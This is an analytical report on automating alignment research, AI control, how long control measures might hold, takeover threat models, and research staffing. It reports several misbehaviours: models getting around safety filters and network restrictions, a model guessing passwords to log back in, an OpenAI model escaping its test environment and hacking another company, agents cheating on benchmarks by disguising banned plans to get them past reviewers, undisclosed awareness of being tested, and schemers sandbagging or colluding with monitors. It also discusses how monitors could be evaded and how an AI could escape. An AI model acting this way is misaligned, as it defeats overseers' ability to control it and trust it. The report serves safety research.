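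Automated researchers could shorten some kinds of serial work more than others. At Kokotajlo's hundredfold speed, 25 years of pure thought would take three months. A three-month training run would still take three months unless the company also had more or better chips. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how such limits might affect technological growth once AI automates research. Mild limits would slow the acceleration, and severe ones could prevent it. But automated researchers' judgement might improve much faster than humans' does, which would help even with work that extra copies couldn't speed up.

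### What recent test results show

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports on the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction or, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. It did so to finish the user's task, and Anthropic saw no sign that it was pursuing an aim of its own. One intermediate version, accidentally logged out of a service, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

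Such a low rate is good news for getting useful work from the model, but it is weaker evidence about the worst case. At just under 0.01%, the model would still make almost a hundred attempts per million responses, and one of them could matter a great deal. The same month, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview describes this as the first real event to combine behaviours already seen separately.

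The scores haven't risen with every release. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 and slightly behind the earlier Mythos Preview. A better score also doesn't always mean a lower risk. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, quotes Anthropic as saying that the model was its best aligned by a significant margin but also likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk so far. A more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the alignment risk as very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that alignment across the field is improving as models become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

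These results also come from systems that are not yet candidates for handoff. Anthropic says Opus 5 does not seem close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. An audit of Opus 5 can show how well current methods work on that model, but candidates for handoff will be able to do things it cannot.

Another difficulty is that models often recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did so at significant rates and didn't always mention it in its written reasoning. Opus 5 also did so at an elevated rate, though less than some other recent models. Anthropic responded by using real codebases and material from real sessions in its audits, and it thinks the model's awareness is unlikely to have significantly undermined its conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, argues that Anthropic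 underestimates how often the model recognises a test. It adds that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they judge, so they may share its blind spots. It doesn't claim that the model is unsafe. Removing a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests left it both less suspicious and better behaved, which is some evidence for Anthropic's view.

A further problem, which *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges, is that a developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes may end up selecting one that is good at passing. Suppose aligned models always pass and misaligned ones pass 5% of the time. If half of all training attempts produce an aligned model, the developer needs about two attempts to get a pass, and there is about a 5% chance that the model which passes is misaligned. If only one attempt in a hundred produces an aligned model, the developer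 needs about 17 attempts, and the chance is 83%. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence of alignment when alignment is hard, and how hard it is is what the developer was hoping to learn. The number of failed attempts helps show this difficulty, so a company that publishes only the final score leaves out some of the most useful evidence.

Results on tasks that people find hard to judge would show more clearly how much alignment work remains. Leike reports that his team spent a good part of 2025 trying to oversee hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. The team doesn't really know why, though it suspects that the tasks it had answers for don't benefit much from reasoning. He still expects automated alignment research to be possible, because researchers can measure progress in several other areas. Hubinger wants researchers to build models whose misalignment only interpretability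 can reveal, and then practise removing it. Success at this would be better evidence about superintelligence than another record score on the automated audit, which measures behaviour that people already know how to recognise.

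## Can AI systems speed up alignment research, and does that depend on control?

Most plans for finishing alignment in time rely on AI systems to do much of the research, partly because so few people do it. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic AI risk at roughly 600 in 2025. A company could quickly exceed that number by running thousands of copies of a capable AI system.

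A company that uses AI systems for alignment research may be unable to trust them, so it needs control too. Safeguards let it use systems that might be misaligned to finish the research sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment would take people ten years on their own and three years with AI researchers, and that nobody can rule out scheming. Without safeguards, the company either leaves the systems idle and takes ten years, or uses them and risks sabotage. Safeguards that hold would let it use the systems and finish in three years, saving up to seven. Control saves no time if the systems can't do the research, or if people can't tell the systems' good research from the bad.

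According to Transformer, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic has argued that automating alignment research will be crucial, and Greenblatt says AI companies fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust". These are reasons to want automation to work, but whether it can work depends on what AI systems can do as researchers.

### What automated researchers have done so far

AI systems do best on problems that come with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix in small open models. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, chose a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and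 got a score from a separate evaluator. It then looked at what the other agents had tried and started again.

A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved all of them. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad*. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

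Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to design methods. Each had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct comparison. Each person submitted a proposal without seeing how it scored, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of that many noisy scores inflates the result. For three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities, but a second try might have fixed that. The participants also may not have been the strongest people in the field.

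The difference in price is harder to dismiss, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose what to measure, agents should search for methods, and people should then refine the promising ones.

They also tested whether a model could align a more capable successor, which is closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 and tried more than 50 solutions. The best one scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, and the audit covered only the same ten failures.

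Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for chips. One question, which is close to alignment research, was about the characters that a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The papers' own authors graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with scores of two and one out of six.

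The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken machines. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the same problems appeared.

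Two projects are a small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But their scores were so low that bias probably doesn't explain much of the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own staff use agents. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its agents worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But even among the tasks that succeeded, over half of those that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

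*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (November 2026), a more recent test, also found that agents were weakest at choosing what to do. It compared AI research ideas with those in human papers. The best AI idea for each paper matched 42% of the checklist items about the research problem but only 12% of those about the method. But a method that differs from the published one could be just as good. Companies have also released stronger models since the experiments with Opus 4.8, and their judgement may be better. These include Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi lists as new in his weekly newsletter (*AI #195*).

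### How much faster could the whole programme go?

A system that does the engineering but can't choose a good experiment speeds up only part of the research. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole programme goes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it to a programme that would take people ten years.

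| Share of work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 80% | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 2.0 years |
| 95% | 1.5 years | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

Increasing the share of the work that AI can do helps much more than making it faster. If AI can do half of the work, making it infinitely fast instead of ten times faster than people saves only six months. Getting it to do 80% of the work, still at ten times the speed, saves two years and eight months. In the 80% case, people spend 71% of the remaining time on the fifth of the work that AI can't do. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

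Nobody knows the right value of s for alignment. Chen and colleagues' experiment would justify a high value, because the agents did nearly everything after people had chosen the failures and the tests. The projects Kirgis and colleagues set would justify a lower one, because although engineering probably took many of the hours, speeding it up gained little when the agents were answering the wrong questions.

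The formula also leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it themselves, the 2.8-year programme takes 3.6 years, and if checking takes half as long, it takes 6.8. If checking takes as long as doing the work, the programme takes 10.8 years, and the company would have finished sooner without AI. Safeguards against sabotage add to the checking, but ordinary quality control could easily take more time than those safeguards, especially for research that people find hard to judge.

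### If capabilities research speeds up too

Finishing alignment research sooner doesn't help if superintelligence arrives sooner by the same proportion. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take ten years and superintelligence eight. If AI does 80% of both kinds of research ten times faster, superintelligence arrives in 2.2 years and alignment is ready in 2.8. Alignment is still late, by seven months instead of two years. To finish first, alignment research would need more than 1.25 times the speed-up that capabilities research gets. The faster pace also leaves less time for anything that AI doesn't speed up, such as passing a law.

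Alignment may well get the smaller speed-up. A capabilities researcher can train a model, measure its performance, change the training and try again. Chen and colleagues could work in much the same way because each test took about half an hour. They warn that harder failures may appear only after a system has worked on its own for days, which would make experiments slow and expensive, and they worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities. If AI speeds up 80% of capabilities research but only half of alignment research, superintelligence still arrives in 2.2 years, while alignment takes 5.5. AI assistance therefore increases alignment's lag from two years to more than three.

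Developers already expect capabilities to accelerate. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. OpenAI says it can't assume alignment and safety will keep pace.

A company can change the balance by assigning nearly all of its AI researchers, and most of its chips, to alignment. Alignment can then speed up more than other research, even though AI is worse at it. But resources don't move to safety by themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, researchers' use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59% over the following week. Their use for other models rose by 17%, which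 made up for about 85% of the decline. OpenAI concluded that computing power will naturally flow to other uses when new controls restrict one of them.

Control doesn't settle this question either, because a company can also use a contained system to build the next one. So the head of the team of 100 can count on the years control might save only if the company's leaders have agreed in advance to use the AI labour for safety.

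### Research that looks right and isn't

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that even if the company does use its AI systems for alignment research and none of them is scheming, their work could still convince the company that a dangerous system is safe. Wentworth describes the same failure when he says that early systems are much more likely to mislead people through poor work than through plotting.

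The company will eventually need to estimate how likely its next system is to be scheming. It can't measure this directly, because it would have to put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happened. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests and deliberately misaligned test models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real system. People are often bad at such judgements. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and it took the Michelson–Morley experiment and Einstein's special relativity to change their minds. Physicists could correct the mistake because they could safely keep testing the idea, whereas a company that is wrong about alignment may find out only after it has deployed the system.

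Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch. Developers train systems on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be ones people don't notice. Some errors will be so strange that reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers will also have far more work to check, and some of it may rest on arguments that people can't follow.

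Their most interesting point is that additional AI-written papers provide little extra evidence if they might all share the same false assumption. In an example with this report's own numbers, ten such papers each report a test that an aligned system always passes and a scheming system passes half the time. If the company starts with a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and the tests are independent, ten passes lower that chance to about 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that all ten papers share a false assumption that would let a schemer pass every test, the chance of scheming is still about 17%, and a hundred more papers with the same assumption would hardly lower it. Copies of one model are quite likely to share an assumption like that, because they have the same training and reason in the same ways.

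Automated reviewers can already rate AI-written research as highly as human work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), papers by Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code got an average review score of 5.45, compared with 5.42 for human submissions to a leading conference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which ten of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed automated review. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in some of those ten.

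Human experts are harder to fool, at least for now. The graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues saw through both papers, and one complained that an agent had made "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts to a general conclusion. But these graders had spent months answering the same questions, an unusual advantage that nobody will have when an AI system proposes a way to align superintelligence.

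### Which part of the problem does control address?

Control addresses deliberate sabotage by an AI system, but not honest mistakes, which could produce the same flawed paper. It can keep a system away from the data that will be used to score it, compare its code with its description of that code, and have other models look for signs of bad intent. If all this works, the company has the equivalent of an honest researcher, but still has to check whether the research is right. Shlegeris similarly counts getting useful research out of a scheming system as control, but not getting it out of a system that isn't scheming.

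A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose sabotage has a 20% chance of ruining the research programme and, if it doesn't, honest error has a 40% chance of ruining it. The programme then has a 48% chance of producing sound results. Perfect control would raise that to 60%, and halving the risk of honest error would raise it to 64%. If the two risks were swapped, perfect control would raise the chance from 48% to 80%, while halving the risk of honest error would raise it only to 54%.

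Chen and colleagues used several safeguards of this kind. They monitored 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, which could score higher by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate a benchmark or disguised a banned plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so this is weak evidence that the same monitor would catch a schemer. The monitor could also only detect rule-breaking, so it wouldn't flag an agent that honestly improved its score on a misleading benchmark.

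Control researchers could still help with honest errors. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them with AI help. Control researchers already test safeguards in a similar way, and the exercise would show how many of the planted errors get through a company's review. Those errors might not resemble the ones an honest system makes, though, so the share of honest errors that review misses could be higher.

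### Getting research that people can rely on

One way round the problem is to give AI systems only work that people can check. Chen and colleagues chose well-known failures partly for this reason, and people can also check much of the field's engineering. In one online debate, a researcher guessed that a huge amount of ordinary machine-learning research, done well with the help of powerful AI, could cut the risk of AI takeover from 50% to 5%. A sceptic raised a version of the ten-paper problem, replying that many of the proposed techniques would probably succeed or fail together, so a tenfold reduction was too much to expect.

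Checkable work also has limits. Agents can't raise their score on a failure nobody has seen yet, because no benchmark exists for it. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict which new failures the next generation will show, and building a realistic test as soon as someone has a few examples. Even a task that looks easy to check requires judgement about what to test and how to read the results.

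Companies need better ways to get a system's full effort on research that people can't easily check. A scheming system might deliberately hand in mediocre work. If the task has a reliable score, developers can train the system to raise it, which makes deliberate underperformance hard to sustain. An honest system can also underperform. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to explore for longer, but the agents still settled on an approach too early. Chen and colleagues had more success by accepting only methods that another model judged novel. For power seeking, the winning method's novelty score rose from 42 to 66, compared with 41 for human ideas. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

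Bowkis and colleagues discuss two more general approaches. A developer can train a system on tasks that people can judge, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't judge. Or people can break a hard question into parts and judge those, perhaps with AI systems debating each other in front of them. But checking whether the skill has carried over requires someone who can judge the harder tasks. And people who break a question into parts still need a way to combine the answers when those answers depend on the same assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing these methods on questions that an expert can judge and a novice can't. If novices using a method reach the expert's answer, that is some reason to trust the method where there are no experts.

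A company could also offer a possibly misaligned system something it wants, such as future computing power or money for a cause it favours, in return for admitting its aims and working honestly. A schemer that sees a 5% chance of taking over might prefer a guaranteed reward that it values 10% as much as taking over. Control makes such offers more attractive, because better safeguards lower the schemer's chance of success.

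The schemer would have to believe the offer, which may be difficult when developers routinely put systems in fictional situations to test them. A company that wants to use deals therefore needs a record of keeping its promises before it makes an important one. The company also has to know whether the schemer kept its side of the deal. If nobody can judge the research yet, the company could hold back part of the reward until someone can. But a deal can only change what a system chooses to do, so it gives no protection against mistakes the system doesn't know it has made.

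## How long would control remain useful?

Safeguards can save a company years of alignment research only if they hold during that research. Alec Harris doubts they will hold for long. His post *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* starts from the control window, in which AI systems could take over without control research but not with it.

### A narrow window that closes early

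Harris measures capability on a made-up scale and assumes that the systems are misaligned. If companies have only the safeguards they would have had anyway, the weakest system that can take over has 200 units of capability. He then adds the more obvious control measures: a second copy of the model checks the first one's work, staff set up fake opportunities to misbehave, and simple detectors read the model's internal activity. A system now needs 225 units to take over, so the window is 25 units wide.

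Harris expects safeguards to start making a difference only once systems are highly capable, because taking over is hard. A system would have to escape the lab, gain power and overcome human resistance, mostly without any training for those tasks. The first useful safeguards would therefore have to stop a very capable opponent, and each improvement would have to stop an even more capable one. He also thinks such systems will be good at the skills that defeat safeguards. Greenblatt and Shlegeris assumed the reverse when they argued that the first useful systems wouldn't need to be far better than humans at hacking or persuasion.

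Alignment researchers work on algorithms and data, so they don't face an opponent that plans against them. More capable models may need better training methods, but Harris expects aligning them to get harder more slowly than their capability grows. He thinks models start out fairly well aligned because they learn from human text and examples, and that undoing this would take a great deal of reinforcement learning.

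Harris's other writing suggests that companies will do a great deal of training on long tasks. As summarised in PulseAugur's *Power-seeking agents will likely be developed*, he expects this training to make models choose whatever actions achieve their goals, including gaining power. Hubinger worries most about the same kind of training. So alignment methods would also remain useful for only a limited time, and ordinary commercial training might end that period.

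One person who replied to Harris expected control to outlast alignment. Training a model to behave well rewards an imperfect measure of good behaviour, which pushes the model towards whatever scores well on that measure. If developers never train the model against a monitor, the monitor only has to withstand the model's own attempts to fool it, which the commenter thought would be easier than withstanding pressure from training. Harris thinks people overstate that pressure. Neither offered measurements.

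Comparing the two windows can also mislead, because control matters most when alignment has failed. Suppose alignment methods have a 70% chance of working up to 300 units and a 30% chance of failing at 150. On average they last until 255, well beyond the 225 at which control fails. But if they do fail at 150, control is the company's only safeguard between 200 and 225.

### From capability to calendar time

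If systems gain 50 units a year, a window of 25 units lasts six months, but at five times that speed it lasts about five weeks. In a separate discussion, a commenter supposed that making a company's servers 10% more secure might force a system to be 1% more capable before it could escape. If escape would otherwise require 200 units, that improvement would delay it by about two weeks at the slower pace and three days at the faster one.

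A shorter window can allow just as much alignment research. Harris suggests adding up the rate of research over the whole window, and if AI also speeds up that research fivefold, five weeks produce as much as six months would have. But there is less time for work that AI doesn't speed up. A team of 100 can put 50 person-years of its own thinking and checking into a six-month window, but only about ten into a five-week one. If the safeguards took three months to set up, as in Greenblatt and Shlegeris's example, a company that waited until the window opened to start would miss the entire five weeks.

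### How fast AI might improve

Forecasts of the pace of AI progress rely heavily on judgement. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. AI first takes over all of a company's coding, then becomes as good as the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, put the chance of getting from full coding automation to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%. The model's own figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised both, partly because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip production and the wider economy.

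If the control window covered a quarter of that distance and progress were steady, Lifland's figures would imply a 30% chance that the window lasts less than three months and a 40% chance that it lasts more than nine. The quarter is arbitrary, and progress probably won't be steady.

Whether progress accelerates depends mainly on whether AI's judgement about research improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the model's median case, it doesn't. If better judgement were the only source of progress, each doubling of the speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each takes less than 70% as long as the last. If the first doubling took six months, the fourth would take about ten months in the median case and about two months at the 70% rate. More chips and better coding would shorten the doublings in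 both cases. A control window that opened at the start would last about as long in either case, but one that opened at the fourth doubling would last about a fifth as long in the fast case. Harris wants the window to come late, when the systems can do more research, but it may also be shortest in calendar time then.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project revised the model to allow for the training a company must do before a better algorithm produces a better system. This lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast progress is. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also allowed for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between full coding automation and AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive work.

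Other evidence in the update suggests faster progress. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which is preparing a test of research judgement, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers people can check. This result is hard to reconcile with the poor choices Kirgis and colleagues saw from agents running Opus 4.8, unless the newer model is much better or judgement on checkable tasks is a weak predictor of judgement in open-ended research.

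Anthropic's surveys of its own staff also suggest rapid change. Reported coding speed rose from 1.25 times the unaided rate with Sonnet 4.5 to four times with Mythos Preview, about seven months later. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among heavy users and the second is a geometric mean. The AI Futures Project thinks staff probably overestimate the benefit. In a study, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, but thought its method gave too low a figure.

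From this evidence, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now doubles coding speed, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that coding will be fully automated when AI makes it about 20 times faster. The gain would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19 times unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, ending around May 2028. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments didn't intervene. These dates leave roughly two years between full coding automation and superintelligence, but the same small group produced both, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

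The dates also depend on how people model them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one parameter in the earlier AI Futures Model could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. It recommends more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up its users' work, and the AI Futures Project now gives that measure the most weight. But a better date for full coding automation doesn't show how quickly AI will improve afterwards. METR's model doesn't forecast that later pace because it treats coding and research judgement as a single skill. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that he trusted the AI Futures Model's forecast of the later pace less than its dates. The head of the team should therefore have a plan that still works if the window lasts only a few weeks.

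### Reasons the window might be wider

One reply to Harris argued that he had put the start of the window too late, because systems that can't yet take over could still sabotage alignment research or run hidden copies of themselves inside the company. If such sabotage becomes possible at 150 units, safeguards are useful from 150 to 225. The window then lasts 18 months instead of six at the slower pace, and about 16 weeks instead of five at the faster one.

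This point is a serious problem for Harris's argument because it doesn't require anyone to control a 225-unit system for longer. A system at 150 units should be easier to stop, and stopping it protects the research the company will need at 200. Another commenter emphasised the threat from unauthorised copies inside the company, which could plan for a long time, settle on a shared strategy and use the company's tools to sabotage later systems. Harris asked why these copies would be easier to prevent than other threats. The commenter said they weren't especially easy to prevent, but that control seemed powerful in general because a company can deny its systems any place to think in secret and can block suspicious actions.

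Safeguards may also be useful for systems that aren't scheming. One commenter imagined a model that cheats on 10% of tasks that are hard for people to oversee. If a company monitored the model's written reasoning and made it redo suspicious steps, the rate might fall to 2%. That would improve alignment experiments well before any system could take over.

When control stops being useful depends largely on whether monitors improve along with the systems they watch. A company could use its newest model to monitor another copy of itself, but the two might collude. It could instead use a strong model that it trusts, but then it has to show that the trust is justified, which is the alignment problem again. Harris thinks restricting what each system can access for a given task may be more durable, because the company then doesn't have to outthink the system at every step, though he expects the benefit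 to be limited. He also gives about a 55% chance that AI systems will be better at inventing control methods than alignment methods, which he considers too uncertain to affect how people should divide their effort now.

Defenders of control put more weight on the tests that a company can run on its actual systems at the critical time. Harris replied that a schemer might use a strategy very different from anything the testers tried. He also thought that later models might differ in important ways, for instance by learning continuously, which could make collusion easier. Testing the actual system accounts for differences between models, but it could still miss the schemer's strategy. The tests also have to fit inside the window. If the window lasts five weeks and a team spends two weeks attacking its safeguards and two more repairing them, the team has one week left to use them.

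### Could control encourage misalignment?

Harris also worries that control might make systems more likely to be misaligned. Many researchers think that a language model learns to play a character, or persona, and that giving it a good one is a plausible way to align it in the near term. If a company constantly treats its models as suspects, the persona may become more hostile.

A commenter described how this could happen. Developers subject today's models to intrusive controls, and accounts of those controls end up in the next generation's training data. The new models learn to associate an AI assistant with an untrusted adversary, and when one of them gets a chance to turn on people, it acts out that role.

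If this is right, it counts against using control at all. Harris points out that it has little bearing on whether to put extra effort into control, because a company that is going to use safeguards anyway will already have most of the downsides. He doesn't find the argument strong enough to recommend giving up control.

A defender of control gave several answers:

- A model whose behaviour changed so easily would be too fragile to be useful, and direct training would mostly settle how it behaves. Harris thought a model might still take on the persona of a very intelligent schemer, since that role would suit its situation.
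- Any misalignment that did result would be a crude kind of role-play and not very dangerous. Harris agreed that some of it might be crude, and could even imagine a system that wanted its developers to catch it, but he didn't think they could rely on that.
- Developers have cheaper remedies than giving up safeguards. They can be honest with their models and say how likely they really think misalignment is. Harris mostly agreed, but worried that a model might still react badly to treatment it took as disrespect.

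Another commenter suggested designing safeguards that the models themselves would accept on reflection.

None of them pointed to an experiment that measures how much harsh treatment increases scheming, but a simple calculation shows how large the increase would have to be to cancel the benefit of control. Suppose 20% of systems would scheme without control and half of the schemers would cause a catastrophe, for a total risk of 10%. If safeguards cut the schemers' success rate to 20%, the total risk falls to 4%. Harsh treatment would have to raise the share of schemers from 20% to 50% to bring the risk back to 10%.

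Even a smaller effect could do harm after the window closes, though. If control raised the share of schemers to 25%, the risk inside the window would be 5%, still half of what it was. After the window closes, when half the schemers succeed again, the risk would be 12.5% instead of 10%. A company that expects a short window therefore has more reason to look for safeguards that don't depend on treating its models as enemies.

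### How many people should work on each?

Harris estimates that established organisations and research groups have about 750 full-time staff in technical AI safety, with about 40 working on control and 180 on alignment. Including less established independent researchers, people on fellowships and university groups raises his total to 1,500, with about 100 on control and 300 on alignment. He based these estimates on a 2025 analysis of the field, which he adjusted to what seemed reasonable. According to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), 200 researchers, engineers and policy professionals attended the April conference on control, but attendance is a poor guide to how many people work on it full time.

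On these estimates, alignment has 3 to 4.5 times as many people as control. Harris recommends about eight times as many. He judges that control work would have about a quarter of the impact of alignment work with equal staffing. He also thinks control has fewer good ideas to explore and would run out of them about twice as fast.

He doesn't write out the calculation, but we can reproduce his answer by assuming that doubling the number of people in a field halves the value of the next researcher there. The best ratio is then alignment's advantage multiplied by how much faster ideas run out in control, which is four times two, or eight. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs, and what each ratio would mean for a team of 100.

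| Alignment's advantage with equal staffing | How much faster control runs out of ideas | Alignment to control | Split of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 times | 8 : 1 | 89 and 11 |
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 : 1 | 80 and 20 |
| 1.5 times | 2 times | 3 : 1 | 75 and 25 |
| Equal | Equal | 1 : 1 | 50 and 50 |

Both of Harris's inputs are guesses, and he says the second rests on intuition. How much less each added researcher contributes is also a guess. If doubling a field's staff reduced the next researcher's value by about 30% instead of half, his two inputs would imply a split of 32 to one. The staffing estimates are partly based on a count, but they describe the current split, so they don't show what it should be.

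Harris would like alignment to grow by drawing people from other areas, such as interpretability, and isn't asking control researchers to leave. If control stayed at 40 people, a ratio of eight to one would require 320 in alignment, 140 more than now. They would have to come from the roughly 530 people who currently do neither, or from outside the field. Harris doesn't think the field being off by a factor of two is a terrible mistake.

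One commenter agreed that alignment should get significantly more people than control but preferred a ratio of three or four to one, which is roughly the current balance by Harris's own figures. The commenter noted that it is easier to get people to work on near-term alignment, because AI companies want it for commercial reasons as well as for safety. But because companies are willing to do this work, additional work by outsiders is less valuable. Harris agreed, and said his ratio included staff inside the companies. If company staff already favored alignment by 16 to one, and an equally large group worked outside, the outsiders would need a ratio of only about five to one to reach his overall ratio.

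The commenter who wanted monitoring for imperfectly aligned models preferred a ratio of two or three to one, and Mark Xu's guess for readers of *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control* was close to even. A company doesn't have to copy a field-wide ratio. It can use alignment research that others publish, but its own staff have to fit safeguards to its computers and test them there, so its team of 100 may need more people on control than that ratio implies.

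## How much is extra time worth, and who could obtain it?

A company can lengthen the human-level period by slowing down and using up its lead over competitors, but this adds months at most. Governments could add years, but only if they cooperated in ways they never have on AI.

### Five plans, from ten years to none

In October 2025, Greenblatt set out five plans for dealing with misaligned AI and ordered them by how much political will each one needs.

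| Plan | Who has to be willing | Lead time for safety work | How they would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in capability |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety effort |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Work on misalignment, then a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
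| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | Almost none | Getting what research it can from the AIs on limited computing power, and preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Trying to create the political will for a better plan |

Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Spread over about ten years, that 68-point difference averages 6.8 percentage points a year. The early years probably reduce risk by more than this average and the later ones by less. If every year removed the same proportion of the remaining risk, the first would remove about 16 points and the tenth about two.

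But time accounts for only part of the difference. Plans D and E both give a company little lead time, and they differ mainly in that a few people are trying to reduce the risk under Plan D. A world that managed Plan A would also have governments that took the danger seriously and companies that had stopped racing. Ten extra years wouldn't bring the risk down to 7% if the companies spent them as they would under Plan E. If half of the 68-point difference comes from greater effort, each extra year is worth 3.4 points on average.

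Other people's estimates also differ from Greenblatt's. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts a plan like this one. He may be including disasters other than AI takeover, since he also worries about war and the concentration of power. He and his co-authors put the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5% to 20%.

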